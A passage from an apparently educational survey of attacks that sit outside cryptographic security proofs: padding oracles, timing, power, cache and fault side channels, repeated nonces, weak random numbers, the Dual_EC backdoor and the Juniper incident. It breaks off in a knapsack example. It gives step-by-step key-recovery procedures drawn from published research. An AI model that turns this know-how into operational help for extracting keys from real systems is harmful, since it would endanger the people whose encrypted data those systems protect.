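POODLE only requires the attacker to see whether the receiver accepts a message, which any useful receiver reveals. Most browsers and servers supported newer protocol versions by 2014, but browsers would retry with SSL 3.0 after a failed connection, and an attacker on the network could cause that failure.

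### The same leak in RSA

Before encrypting any traffic, the two sides need a shared key. In older versions of TLS, the client could choose a secret and send it to the server encrypted with RSA. The client first padded the secret using PKCS #1 v1.5, which puts the bytes 00 02, random nonzero bytes and a zero byte in front of it.

Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack exploits RSA's multiplicative property. From a captured ciphertext of the padded secret m, the attacker computes another ciphertext that decrypts to ms mod N, for a chosen number s. If the server accepts the padding, ms mod N begins with 00 02 and so lies in a narrow, known range. Each acceptance rules out many values of m, and the attacker uses the remaining values to choose the next s, until only one value is left. For a 1024-bit key, this takes roughly a million queries, because the server rejects most of them and a rejection reveals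 little about m.

Manger's 2001 attack on RSA-OAEP is a clearer example of an attack outside the model, because RSA-OAEP had a security proof. The proof's decryption oracle gives the same answer for every invalid ciphertext, but a real receiver first checks that the decrypted number begins with a zero byte and then checks OAEP's redundancy. If error messages or timing show which check failed, the attacker learns whether ms mod N is below a known limit, where m is the padded message, N is the modulus and s is a number the attacker chooses. The attacker can choose each s so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining candidates for m, and the attack therefore needs only slightly more queries than the modulus has bits, about 1,100 for a 1024-bit key.

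TLS kept the old RSA padding but required servers to hide whether the padding was valid. A server that found bad padding was supposed to continue with a random secret, so that the connection would fail later, as it would with any other wrong secret. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young reported that many servers still revealed bad padding through different error messages, closed connections or delays. They called their attack ROBOT and found vulnerable hosts on 27 of the 100 most popular web domains. To demonstrate it, they signed a message with the private key of Facebook's website, which they could do because RSA decryption and signing use the same private-key operation.

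In 2023, 25 years after Bleichenbacher's work, Hubert Kario's Marvin attack showed that several cryptographic libraries still leaked whether padding was valid through their timing. He measured differences too small for earlier tests to detect, some of which came from the handling of large numbers after decryption rather than from the padding check. Kario recommended ending the use of PKCS #1 v1.5 padding for encryption.

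### What TLS 1.3 removed

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed both targets. It has no CBC modes and allows only dedicated authenticated encryption, such as GCM, in which the receiver verifies a tag on the ciphertext before acting on any plaintext. An altered message fails this check whatever its plaintext would have been, so the attacker learns nothing from the rejection. The protocol also dropped RSA encryption of the shared secret. The client and server now agree on a key using Diffie-Hellman, and the server uses its RSA key only for signatures.

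Servers that still accept older protocol versions with the old options can be vulnerable. If such a server uses one RSA key for everything, its TLS 1.3 connections can also be at risk, because a fast enough Bleichenbacher attack through an older version could forge the signature that the server uses to identify itself in TLS 1.3.

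## Timing, power, cache and fault attacks

In the padding oracle attacks on TLS, attackers used a server's response time to learn whether a check had failed. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes for a private-key operation can reveal the key itself. Over the next ten years, researchers extracted keys from power consumption, memory use and computing errors. None of these attacks needs a faster factoring algorithm or a weakness in AES, and security proofs do not rule them out.

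A security model treats the key holder as a box that returns a correct output for each input, and it leaves out time and power consumption. Reductions depend on this omission because the solver never performs the real private-key operation and so has no real timings or power measurements to provide. An attacker that needs them would fail when the solver runs it. Fault attacks use only the box's outputs, but some of those outputs are wrong, which the model does not allow.

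### Finding an exponent from its running time

RSA and Diffie-Hellman compute y^x mod n, where x is secret. A simple program works through the bits of x, squaring a running value for each bit and also multiplying it by y if the bit is 1. The total time obviously depends on how many bits are 1. Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, recovered every bit by using the fact that a multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others:

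1. Record the running time for many known values of y.
2. Suppose that the first b bits of x are known. For each y, compute the running value that the device had reached after those bits.
3. Guess the next bit, work out how long the next step would take for each y, and subtract this from the measured total.
4. See how much the remaining times vary. A correct guess removes one source of variation, so they vary less. A wrong guess subtracts unrelated numbers, so they vary more.
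5. Keep the better guess and move on to the next bit.

Kocher tested his timing attack on a 120 MHz PC. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A whole exponentiation took about 420,000 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 235. With 250 timings, the correct guess for a bit left less variation than a wrong one in 88% of trials. The attacker can also detect an earlier mistake, because after a wrong bit no later guess reduces the variation.

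Random delays are a poor defence because the attacker can average them out. If an attack needs 1,000 timings when the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, adding random delays that bring it to one second increases this to only about 10 million. Kocher recommended blinding instead. Before signing m, the device picks a random v, signs m·v^e mod n, and divides the result by v. The attacker no longer knows which number the device is raising to the secret power, so they cannot carry out step 2.

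### Differential power analysis

A chip's power consumption depends on the data it is processing. An attacker can measure it by putting a small resistor in a smart card's power line and recording the voltage across it. In 1999, suitable equipment cost less than $400. A recording of a single operation, called a trace, is sometimes enough to show which instructions the card executed. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) described a statistical method that also works when the differences in power consumption are too small to see.

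DES encrypts in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, and six bits of key material go into each one. The attack works backwards from the ciphertext:

1. Record the traces and ciphertexts of about 1,000 encryptions.
2. Guess the six key bits for one S-box in the last round. Use the guess and each ciphertext to calculate one bit of the data that the card held just before that round.
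3. Sort the traces into two groups according to this bit, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Look for spikes. If the guess is right, the groups really do differ in that bit, and the averages differ at the moments when the card was handling it. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random and the difference is nearly flat.

Power traces let an attacker test a DES key in small pieces. There are 64 guesses for each of the eight S-boxes, so 512 guesses give 48 of the 56 key bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs and guesses the whole key may need 2⁵⁶ trials.

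In one measurement, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the normal variation at that moment. Averaging over more traces reduces the noise, so shielding the chip or adding noise makes the attack take longer but doesn't remove the leak. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

Masking defends against the attack by removing the correlation it depends on. The device picks a fresh random r, splits each sensitive value x into r and x ⊕ r, and computes with the two parts separately. Either part alone is random, so sorting traces by a bit of x shows no difference. An attacker can still combine measurements from two moments in the same trace, one for each part. The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* covers such second-order attacks on masked AES. Splitting values into more parts makes the attack harder but slows the device.

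### AES tables and the shared cache

Software often computes AES with precomputed tables of 256 entries. In the first round, each table index is a byte of the plaintext XORed with a byte of the key. A program that finds out which entries another program reads therefore learns about the key.

Processors keep recently used memory in a small, fast cache that all running programs share. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005) exploited this sharing in *Cache attacks and Countermeasures* with a method called Prime+Probe. The attacker's program fills the cache with its own data, has the victim encrypt a known plaintext, and then times how long its data takes to read again. Slow reads show where the victim's table entries have displaced the attacker's data.

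The cache usually holds these tables in blocks of 16 entries, so the attacker learns only the first hexadecimal digit of an index. Suppose that whenever a plaintext byte starts with 3, the encryption uses block 6 of the table. The key byte then starts with 3 ⊕ 6 = 5. Later rounds use the same table, so the encryption also uses any other given block about 90% of the time, but it uses only the right block every time. Without noise, a few dozen useful measurements are enough to identify the right block. Finding the first digit of every key byte gives half of a 128-bit key, and a similar analysis of the second round gives the rest.

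*Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (2009), the full version of Tromer, Osvik and Shamir's work, reports an attack on an encrypted Linux disk partition. A program allowed only to write to a file on that partition recovered the full AES key after 800 writes, with 65 milliseconds of measurements and 3 seconds of analysis. The operating system's memory protection hid the key and the contents of the AES lookup tables, but not the pattern of access to those tables. Bernstein independently published a simpler attack that only times whole encryptions. When Tromer and colleagues ran his code against the same kind of partition, they found no signal after ten hours.

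AES itself was not broken, and the proofs that assume its outputs look random still hold. Many processors now have instructions that compute AES without tables in memory.

### One wrong signature

An RSA signer can save about three quarters of the work by computing the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, the secret factors of the modulus N, and then combining the two results into one number modulo N. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), the expanded version of a 1997 paper, showed that an error in one of the two separate computations reveals the factors.

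With p = 11, q = 17, N = 187 and the public exponent 3, a signer signing the number 5 gets 3 modulo 11 and 11 modulo 17. The signature is 113, the only number below 187 with these remainders. Anyone can check that 113³ mod 187 = 5.

Now suppose that a bit flips in the second half and the signer gets 10 instead of 11. The combined result is 146. The correct and faulty signatures still agree modulo 11 but not modulo 17, so their difference is a multiple of 11 but not of 17:

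146 − 113 = 33, gcd(33, 187) = 11.

Computing a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with thousands of digits, so the attacker has factored N without solving the hard problem. Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attacker doesn't need the correct signature if they know the signed number. Here 146³ mod 187 = 82, and gcd(82 − 5, 187) = gcd(77, 187) = 11. The attack works with any kind of error that leaves one half of the computation correct.

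If the signer does not split the computation, the attack needs many more faulty signatures, around 1,000 for a 1024-bit key. When Boneh and colleagues published their results, they knew of no physical experiments with such attacks. *Beware of RSA Fault Attacks* (2022) discusses later work by Sullivan, Sippe and Wustrow on how a passive observer can compromise TLS keys when servers make transient errors.

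The simplest defence is to verify every signature before releasing it, which takes little computation when the public exponent is small. For larger exponents, Adi Shamir suggested choosing a small random number r, computing the two halves modulo pr and qr, and checking that they agree modulo r. This detects a random error in either half but not an error in the step that combines them. Padding the message with random bits unknown to the attacker also stops the attack, because the attacker never sees two signatures on the same number and doesn't know which number the signer used. Other signature schemes lose this protection when they use deterministic nonces.

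### How dummy operations help an attacker

A defence against one of these attacks can make another easier. To hide which exponent bits are 1, a programmer may have the device multiply by y for every bit and discard the result when the bit is 0. Kocher warned that this does not make the running time constant, because the later steps still depend on the key. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the extra multiplications also help an attacker who can cause faults.

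The attacker disturbs the chip during one chosen multiplication. If the output is still correct, the device must have discarded that multiplication, so the key bit is 0; otherwise it is 1. Checking the signature before release does not prevent this attack, because the attacker only needs to see whether the device returns a signature.

### Constant-time code and what it takes for granted

The standard software defence against timing and cache attacks is constant-time programming, in which a program's running time may vary but must not depend on secrets. The programmer avoids branches and memory addresses that depend on secret data, and instructions whose duration depends on their inputs. Developers used this approach to repair TLS libraries after Lucky Thirteen. It works only if the compiler and the processor behave as the programmer expects. Kocher warned in 1996 about compiler optimizations,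 cache hits and variable instruction times.

KyberSlash is a pair of timing vulnerabilities in software for Kyber, the scheme behind the ML-KEM standard. Kyber's official reference code had no secret-dependent branches or memory accesses, but it divided secret values by the constant 3329, and division instructions take longer for some inputs than for others. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025), in *KyberSlash*, found that the common compiler gcc generally keeps the division when asked to produce small programs, a popular setting for embedded devices. The problem was easy to miss, because programmers could reasonably expect a compiler to replace division by a constant with a faster multiplication, and a quick test would usually have confirmed this.

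KyberSlash describes two timing vulnerabilities in implementations of Kyber, both caused by divisions whose running time depends on secret data. By sending specially made ciphertexts to a device and measuring its decryption times, an attacker can recover the secret key. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the attack on the first vulnerability recovered the key in two to four hours in all ten tests. The attack on the second took less than four minutes on a small Arm processor, also in all ten tests. The second vulnerability occurs when the receiver encrypts the decrypted message again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. The division is harmless when a sender encrypts, because its output is public anyway, but the same code handles secret data when the receiver repeats the encryption. Kyber's proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks needs this repeated encryption, which gave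 attackers a new source of timing information.

Library maintainers quickly removed the divisions. Bernstein and colleagues also extended a testing tool to detect variable-time instructions that operate on secrets. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found several potential vulnerabilities. Another remedy is to formally verify constant-time code.

Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack, affects programs whose instructions always take the same number of clock cycles. Programmers had assumed that the length of a cycle does not depend on the data. But modern processors adjust their clock speed to stay within power and temperature limits, and Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* that these adjustments can depend on the data being processed. An attacker can therefore detect differences in power consumption by timing a distant server, without physical access to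 the hardware. The researchers recovered full keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, another post-quantum scheme. They sent ciphertexts that caused thousands of high-power or low-power operations depending on a single key bit, which made the difference large enough to measure.

Intel said all its processors were affected. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, neither Intel nor AMD planned to change its processors' microcode. Turning off the highest clock speeds usually prevents the leak but makes the computer much slower. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead had their SIKE software reject the special ciphertexts, which slowed decryption by 5% in one library and 11% in the other. In 2023 the researchers extended the attack to ECDSA signatures and Classic McEliece.

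GoFetch, published in March 2024, exploited the way Apple's M-series processors inspect data and, if a value looks like a memory address, may load whatever is stored there. Programmers who write constant-time code assume that a processor fetches memory only from addresses the program uses or is likely to use next. The researchers chose inputs for which an intermediate value would look like an address only if a guess about the key was right, then checked the cache to see whether the processor had loaded data from that address. They recovered keys from constant-time implementations of RSA, Diffie-Hellman, Kyber and the signature scheme Dilithium.

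In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on server processors that encrypt their memory to protect customers' data from whoever operates the machine. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value stored at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers recorded the traffic between processor and memory and used repeated ciphertexts to recover a signing key from OpenSSL's constant-time code. Constant-time code hides which addresses a program uses but not whether the values stored there repeat. Intel and AMD say their protections do not cover such physical attacks.

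### Putting leakage into the model

Theorists responded by changing the security model. In leakage-resilient cryptography, the attacker may also choose a leakage function. The referee applies it to the secret key or the device's internal state and gives the attacker the output. The model limits the leakage because a function that returned the whole key would make security impossible. In a typical theorem, a scheme stays secure as long as the attacker learns no more than half the bits of the secret key.

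Kocher and colleagues had outlined a similar approach in 1999. The designer would state how much leakage the scheme can tolerate, engineers would reduce the device's leakage to that level, and reviewers would confirm that the product met the limit. Koblitz and Menezes think the last step is impossible, because how much a device leaks depends on its construction, the attacker's distance, and the surrounding system, none of which the protocol controls. They call the model "woefully inadequate" and recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead. They also argue that leakage-resilient protocols tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more opportunities and makes practical countermeasures harder to add.

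The objection to the leakage bound is strong. A one-millisecond power trace sampled at 5 MHz contains 5,000 measurements, far more data than any key. The bound can hold only if it refers to the useful information in the trace, which no instrument measures directly. A better analysis method can also extract more from the same trace.

Defenders of the approach have tried to make the assumption weaker and easier to test. In 2008 Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak constructed a stream cipher that keeps changing its secret state, so the limit applies to each step and the total leakage can be much larger than the key. In 2013 François-Xavier Standaert, Olivier Pereira and Yu Yu accepted that laboratories could not easily verify the earlier limits. They instead assumed that someone without the key can simulate traces that an evaluator cannot distinguish from real ones, and suggested a way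 to do it. In 2014 Jake Longo and colleagues showed how to distinguish those simulated traces from real ones, and proposed another way to make them. Laboratories can test the new assumption and reject it if it fails, which answers part of the objection. But a device that passes has resisted only the methods its evaluators tried, so the theorem still depends on a physical claim that nobody can certify against future attacks.

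## Repeated nonces, weak random numbers and the Dual_EC backdoor

In nearly every security proof, someone first chooses a secret value uniformly at random. If an attacker can guess the value, or if it repeats, the proof no longer applies, and the attacker can often recover the key with simple arithmetic. Computers gather only a little physical randomness and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Many of the failures occurred in one of these two steps, in systems whose ciphers and signatures were sound.

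### Two signatures with one nonce

ECDSA, a signature scheme that web servers and Bitcoin use, works with points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points gives a third, and kG means the sum of k copies of the point G. Computing kG is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to find k from G and kG on a well-chosen curve. Finding k is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point dG.

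To sign a message with hash z, the signer picks a random nonce k, takes r from the x-coordinate of kG, and computes

s = (z + r·d)/k mod n,

where n is the number of different multiples of G. The signature is the pair (r, s). It gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, k and d. The nonce in an encryption scheme can usually be public, but this one has to stay secret, because anyone who learns a single k can solve for d.

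If the signer uses k twice, r is the same in both signatures, so an observer can see the repetition. Subtracting one equation from the other removes d:

k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂), d = (s₁k − z₁)/r (mod n).

Suppose n = 101 and r = 34, the two hashes are 10 and 45, and the corresponding signature values are 32 and 95. Then, modulo 101, the repeated nonce is k = 35/63 = 23 and the private key is d = (32·23 − 10)/34 = 57.

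Sony used ECDSA to ensure that its PlayStation 3 ran only approved software. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same k for every signature. Anyone with two signatures could compute the private key and then sign any program so that the console would accept it.

Even a slight bias in the nonces lets an attacker recover the key, given more signatures. PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, computed its nonces with the hash function SHA-512, whose output has 512 bits. With the curve P-521, a nonce should have up to 521 bits, so the top nine bits were always zero. Each signature revealed nine bits about a 521-bit key. After about 60 signatures, an attacker could recover the key with the same kind of lattice method that appears in the proof for RSA-OAEP. Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann reported the flaw in April 2024. It affected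 versions 0.68 to 0.80, and updating the program did not protect a key that had already been used for enough signatures. PuTTY's nonces for smaller curves had no noticeable bias, because the hash was much longer than the nonce.

### Repeated nonces in GCM

GCM computes its tags with a secret value H, which stays the same as long as the key does. For a message of one block with no header, the tag is

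T = C·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S,

where C is the ciphertext block, L encodes the lengths, and S is a mask that the block cipher computes from the nonce. The mask hides H. If the sender encrypts two such messages with the same nonce, S and L·H cancel when an eavesdropper adds the tags:

T ⊕ T′ = (C ⊕ C′)·H².

The eavesdropper knows everything in this equation except H. Every element of this finite field has exactly one square root, so the eavesdropper can solve for H. Longer messages give an equation with several solutions, and a second repetition or a few trial forgeries will identify the right one. After that, the attacker can alter any message sent under the same key and correct its tag. The repetition also reveals the XOR of the two plaintexts. Antoine Joux described this attack in 2006. The bounds proved for GCM do not cover it, because their security model assumes that the sender never repeats a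 nonce.

In 2016 Hanno Böck and colleagues scanned the internet for HTTPS servers that broke this rule. They found 184 that repeated nonces, some belonging to financial institutions, and showed that an attacker could insert content into the encrypted pages. Over 70,000 more servers chose the 64 variable bits of each nonce at random. A repetition on these servers becomes likely after about 2³² messages under one key, which few connections reach.

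### Keys that anyone could list

In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from its copy of OpenSSL after a testing tool warned about uninitialized memory. The change also stopped the random number generator from mixing in nearly all of its physical randomness. Its output then varied only with the number that the operating system gives each running program, which has at most 32,768 values. For a given type of machine, key type and key length, Debian could produce at most 32,768 different keys, and anyone could compute them all. The flaw lasted until May 2008. It also exposed securely generated DSA keys if people had used them to sign on an affected machine, because the signature nonces were predictable.

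Nadia Heninger and colleagues found a less obvious failure in 2012. They collected public keys from millions of TLS and SSH servers and looked for RSA moduli with a common prime factor. If two devices have the moduli 187 and 209, Euclid's algorithm quickly finds their greatest common divisor, 11, which factors both. Two keys would practically never share a prime if their primes were properly random and of realistic size. But many routers and firewalls generated their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered much randomness. Two of them could start in the same state and choose the same first prime, then reach different states before choosing the second.

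The researchers obtained the RSA private keys of 0.50% of the TLS hosts and 0.03% of the SSH hosts. They also computed the DSA private keys of 1.03% of the SSH hosts from signatures with poor nonces. A reduction to the difficulty of factoring does not cover these RSA keys, because it assumes that the primes are chosen at random.

### Removing the need for fresh randomness

A signer can avoid bad nonces by computing k from the private key and the message with a suitable hash function. Different messages then get unrelated nonces, and signing the same message twice just produces the same signature. A standard for doing this with ECDSA appeared in 2013, and the signature scheme Ed25519 has the method built in.

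The method has to be implemented exactly, as PuTTY's version shows. In February 2025 the maintainers of elliptic, a JavaScript library, fixed a bug that could give a malformed input the same nonce as a different message, in which case the two signatures revealed the key. Deterministic nonces also help an attacker who can cause faults, because a faulty and a correct signature on the same message can share a nonce. Some designers therefore hash fresh random bits along with the key and message, which protects against both a broken random number generator and attacks that rely on repeating a computation.

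For encryption, the simplest remedy is a counter, which TLS 1.3 uses for its nonces. It works only if the device never loses or resets the count, and the key reinstallation attacks on WPA2 forced devices to reset it. Misuse-resistant encryption, which Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton proposed in 2006, tolerates repeated nonces. The sender first computes a tag over the nonce, the header and the message, then encrypts with this tag in place of the nonce. AES-GCM-SIV, standardized in 2019, works this way. If a nonce repeats, an eavesdropper learns only whether the whole message has also repeated. This method needs a second pass through the data, and the sender has to process the last block before it can send the first, which is awkward for long streams and small devices.

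None of this helps with the key itself, which has to come from a random number generator.

### Dual_EC and its two points

NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG among four recommended generators in June 2006. The choice was strange because, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was visibly biased.

The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and uses two fixed public points P and Q on an elliptic curve. Write x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A. In state s₁, the generator computes

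r₁ = x(s₁Q) for the output, and s₂ = x(s₁P) for the next state.

With the curve P-256, Dual_EC drops the top 16 bits of r₁ and returns the other 30 bytes. Recovering s₁ from s₁Q would require solving a discrete logarithm problem.

But P and Q lie in a group of prime order, so there is always some number e for which P = eQ. Finding e from the two points is another discrete logarithm problem, and nobody outside can solve it. Whoever made the points could have known e from the start, by choosing a number d, setting Q = dP, and taking e to be the inverse of d. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, showed how to use this number:

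1. Take 30 bytes of output and try all 2¹⁶ values for the missing bits. About half of them give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves about 2¹⁵ candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute a point A with that x-coordinate. There are two, but they differ only in sign and lead to the same result.
3. Compute eA. For the right candidate, A is s₁Q or its negative, and e·s₁Q = s₁P. Its x-coordinate is the next state, s₂.
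4. Use each candidate state to predict the next two bytes of output, and discard those that predict wrongly.
5. Run the generator forward from the state that is left.

In all of Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, which has a group of 19 points, is small enough to show the whole calculation. Let P = (5, 1) and Q = (3, 1), so that P = 5Q and e = 5. Suppose the state is 2. The generator outputs x(2Q) = 13 and moves to the state x(2P) = 6. An attacker who sees 13 finds the point (13, 7), multiplies it by 5 to get (6, 3), and reads off the new state, 6. The next output will be x(6Q) = 9.

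Attackers often see some output of a generator, because protocols send nonces in the clear and take secret keys from the same source.

### A proof that needed a random Q

Brown and Gjøsteen proved in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* (2007) that Dual_EC is secure if three problems are hard. The best known, the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, is to tell the point abP from a random point, given aP and bP. The x-logarithm problem is to tell an ordinary random point from one whose multiplier is the x-coordinate of a random point. The truncated point problem is to tell shortened x-coordinates from random strings.

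Brown and Gjøsteen's main theorem concerns the output points before truncation. If Q is random and the first two problems are hard, these points look like independent random points, even to an attacker who later learns the state. They noted that the proof "makes essential use of Q being random". If P = eQ, multiplying the point behind each output by e gives the point behind the next state, and the proof relies on the Diffie-Hellman assumption to hide this relation. They wrote that an attacker who knows e can recover the secret state directly.

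The theorem is correct, but it does not apply to a Q of unknown origin. The paper also supported the x-logarithm assumption with only a loose reduction, for a variant of the problem, which turns an attacker with an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ into a Diffie-Hellman solver with an advantage of about 2⁻⁸⁰. The truncated point assumption was false for the number of bits that NIST allowed. The paper estimated that, with 16 bits dropped, an attacker could distinguish an output from random with an advantage of about 1/641, but argued that this did no harm when the outputs served as keys or nonces.

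Daniel Brown knew about the trapdoor before he published the proof. In January 2005, he and Scott Vanstone, both of Certicom, had applied for patents on using Dual_EC as a deliberate back door and on preventing such use. A designer can prevent it by hashing a public seed to derive Q. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and the designer cannot choose d first.

### Warnings and withdrawal

In October 2004, NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that year, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that it could have come from a public procedure, but the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

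According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson reported the attack to the standards committee in 2005. In August 2007, he and Dan Shumow, both at Microsoft, presented it at the Crypto conference. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer knew e. They suggested dropping more of the output and generating a new random Q for each use. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST kept it, saying it had no evidence that anybody held the secret number.

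The standard let users generate their own points but recommended against it, and products had to use the published points to be certified under the government's FIPS rules. Dozens of commercial libraries contained Dual_EC, even though most academic cryptographers considered it dead. It was the default generator in BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security.

In September 2013, reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, *The New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately recommended against using Dual_EC. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it published the final revision in 2015. The controversy had drawn attention away from the standard's other three generators. In *An Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90A Standard*,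 Woodage and Shumow (2018) found that these had received "surprisingly patchy analysis" despite their wide use.

### What the attack costs in TLS

A TLS server reveals only some of its random bytes, often 28 in a row, but the basic attack needs 30. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Niederhagen and colleagues tested whether the attack still works. They didn't know e for the standard points, so they replaced the points in four libraries with their own and then recovered the plaintext of TLS connections.

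The amount of computation the attack needed depended on details unrelated to the curve. The C version of BSAFE sent enough consecutive output for a cluster of 16 processors to find the state in under three seconds. The Java version revealed only 28 bytes, so the attacker had to try up to 2³² possibilities, which took at most 64 minutes. The attack on Microsoft's library took between one and three hours. OpenSSL also mixed the time, a counter and a process number into the state, so an attacker had to guess those values too. Its Dual_EC code had passed certification, but a bug made it fail its self-test, so perhaps nobody ever used it. The researchers fixed the bug for the experiment.

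An eavesdropper can record a connection and run the attack years later. If the server signs with DSA or ECDSA, the eavesdropper can also use the recovered state to compute a signature nonce, and from that the server's long-term private key.

### What is known about the NSA's intent

Kelsey has said that the NSA supplied Dual_EC, and NIST stated in slides from December 2013 that P and Q came from the algorithm's designers at the agency. Johnson's email shows that the NSA rejected a Q that others could check. When the committee discussed the problem in 2005, the NSA answered, according to Kelsey, that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

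Other parts of the Dual_EC history rest on press reports. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. The account of the memos comes from journalists who saw the leaked documents.

It is an inference that the NSA kept e and meant to use it, since nobody has published e for the standard points and there is no public record of an attack that used it. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2014 that the NSA wanted Dual_EC in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to choose such a slow generator, and was happy for others to pick their own points. His account fits badly with the rest of the record. If the NSA had wanted Dual_EC only for its own use, it would have lost nothing by accepting a checkable Q, and it would have had no reason to pay a company to make Dual_EC the default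 for that company's customers.

Bernstein and colleagues see further signs of intent in two changes that made the attack easier. The 2006 version let users mix extra input into the state, which often broke the link between an output and the next state. A March 2007 revision restored the link by adding another state update. Its official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done this. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for TLS to send longer public random values, which would have cut the work of an attack from about 2³¹ to 2¹⁵ steps. The stated reason was "cryptographic parity", which is not a term that cryptographers use. Either change could have an innocent explanation, and the case for a deliberate back door is strong mainly because so many separate decisions favoured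 one.

### Juniper's replaced constant

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt traffic on VPNs, the encrypted connections that link a company's offices and remote staff. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) compared dozens of versions of the software and found that in 2012 someone had changed only Q and the expected answer to a self-test.

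Juniper had added Dual_EC in 2008, with its own Q. In 2013 it assured customers that this was safe, saying in part that ScreenOS used Dual_EC output only as input to a second generator. But the second generator never ran, because the loop that called it continued only while a counter was at most 31, and the routine that fetched the Dual_EC output had already set that counter to 32. ScreenOS therefore output 32 raw bytes from Dual_EC. The same 2008 release had lengthened the nonces in its VPN protocol from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, so the old nonces would have been too short.

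The researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose secret number they knew, and decrypted individual recorded connections. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS without noticing that the second generator was idle. No test of the output could have exposed the new Q, because the output looks the same for any Q to someone without the secret number. Debian's weak keys, by contrast, were found by observing the keys themselves.

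ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) describes the purpose of Dual_EC as "NOBUS" ("nobody but us"), an intelligence term for a back door that only its owner can use. Whoever changed Juniper's Q took over such a back door without building one. Juniper's first patch only restored its old Q, and the company did not promise to remove Dual_EC until the press had covered the researchers' results. It has never explained how it generated that Q, so outsiders don't know whether someone could already decrypt the traffic between 2008 and 2012.

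Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) gives an account of both changes, based mostly on unnamed sources. A former intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Defense Department had required Dual_EC for some contracts, and that the company's engineers knew of the suspected back door when they added the algorithm. Two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The Pentagon would not discuss its dealings with Juniper, and China's foreign ministry objected to attribution without conclusive evidence.

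## Broken hardness assumptions, from knapsacks to SIKE

The attacks on repeated nonces and on Dual_EC left the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem as hard as before. Other schemes broke because somebody solved the problem they relied on. Often this was a special version of a better-known problem, with hidden structure or extra published data, and the better-known problem stayed hard.

### A knapsack with a secret shortcut

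The knapsack problem is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. It is NP-hard. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* reports that the fastest general method then known took about 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers. In the 1970s Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built one of the first public-key cryptosystems from the knapsack problem. With 100 numbers, their system could run more than 100 times faster than RSA.

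The receiver needs a shortcut, and some knapsacks have one. If each number is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, anyone can solve the problem by starting with the largest number and taking each one that still fits. Merkle and Hellman disguised such a list by multiplying it modulo a secret number. Here is a small example:

1. Alice picks the secret list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. She also picks a secret modulus larger than its sum, 61, and a secret multiplier, 17.
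2. She multiplies each number by 17 modulo 61 and publishes the results: 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. (In the full system she also shuffles them.)
3. Bob wants to send the bits 10110. He adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends 34 + 58 + 55 = 147.
4. Alice undoes the disguise by multiplying by 18, the inverse of 17 modulo 61. She gets 147·18 mod 61 = 23.
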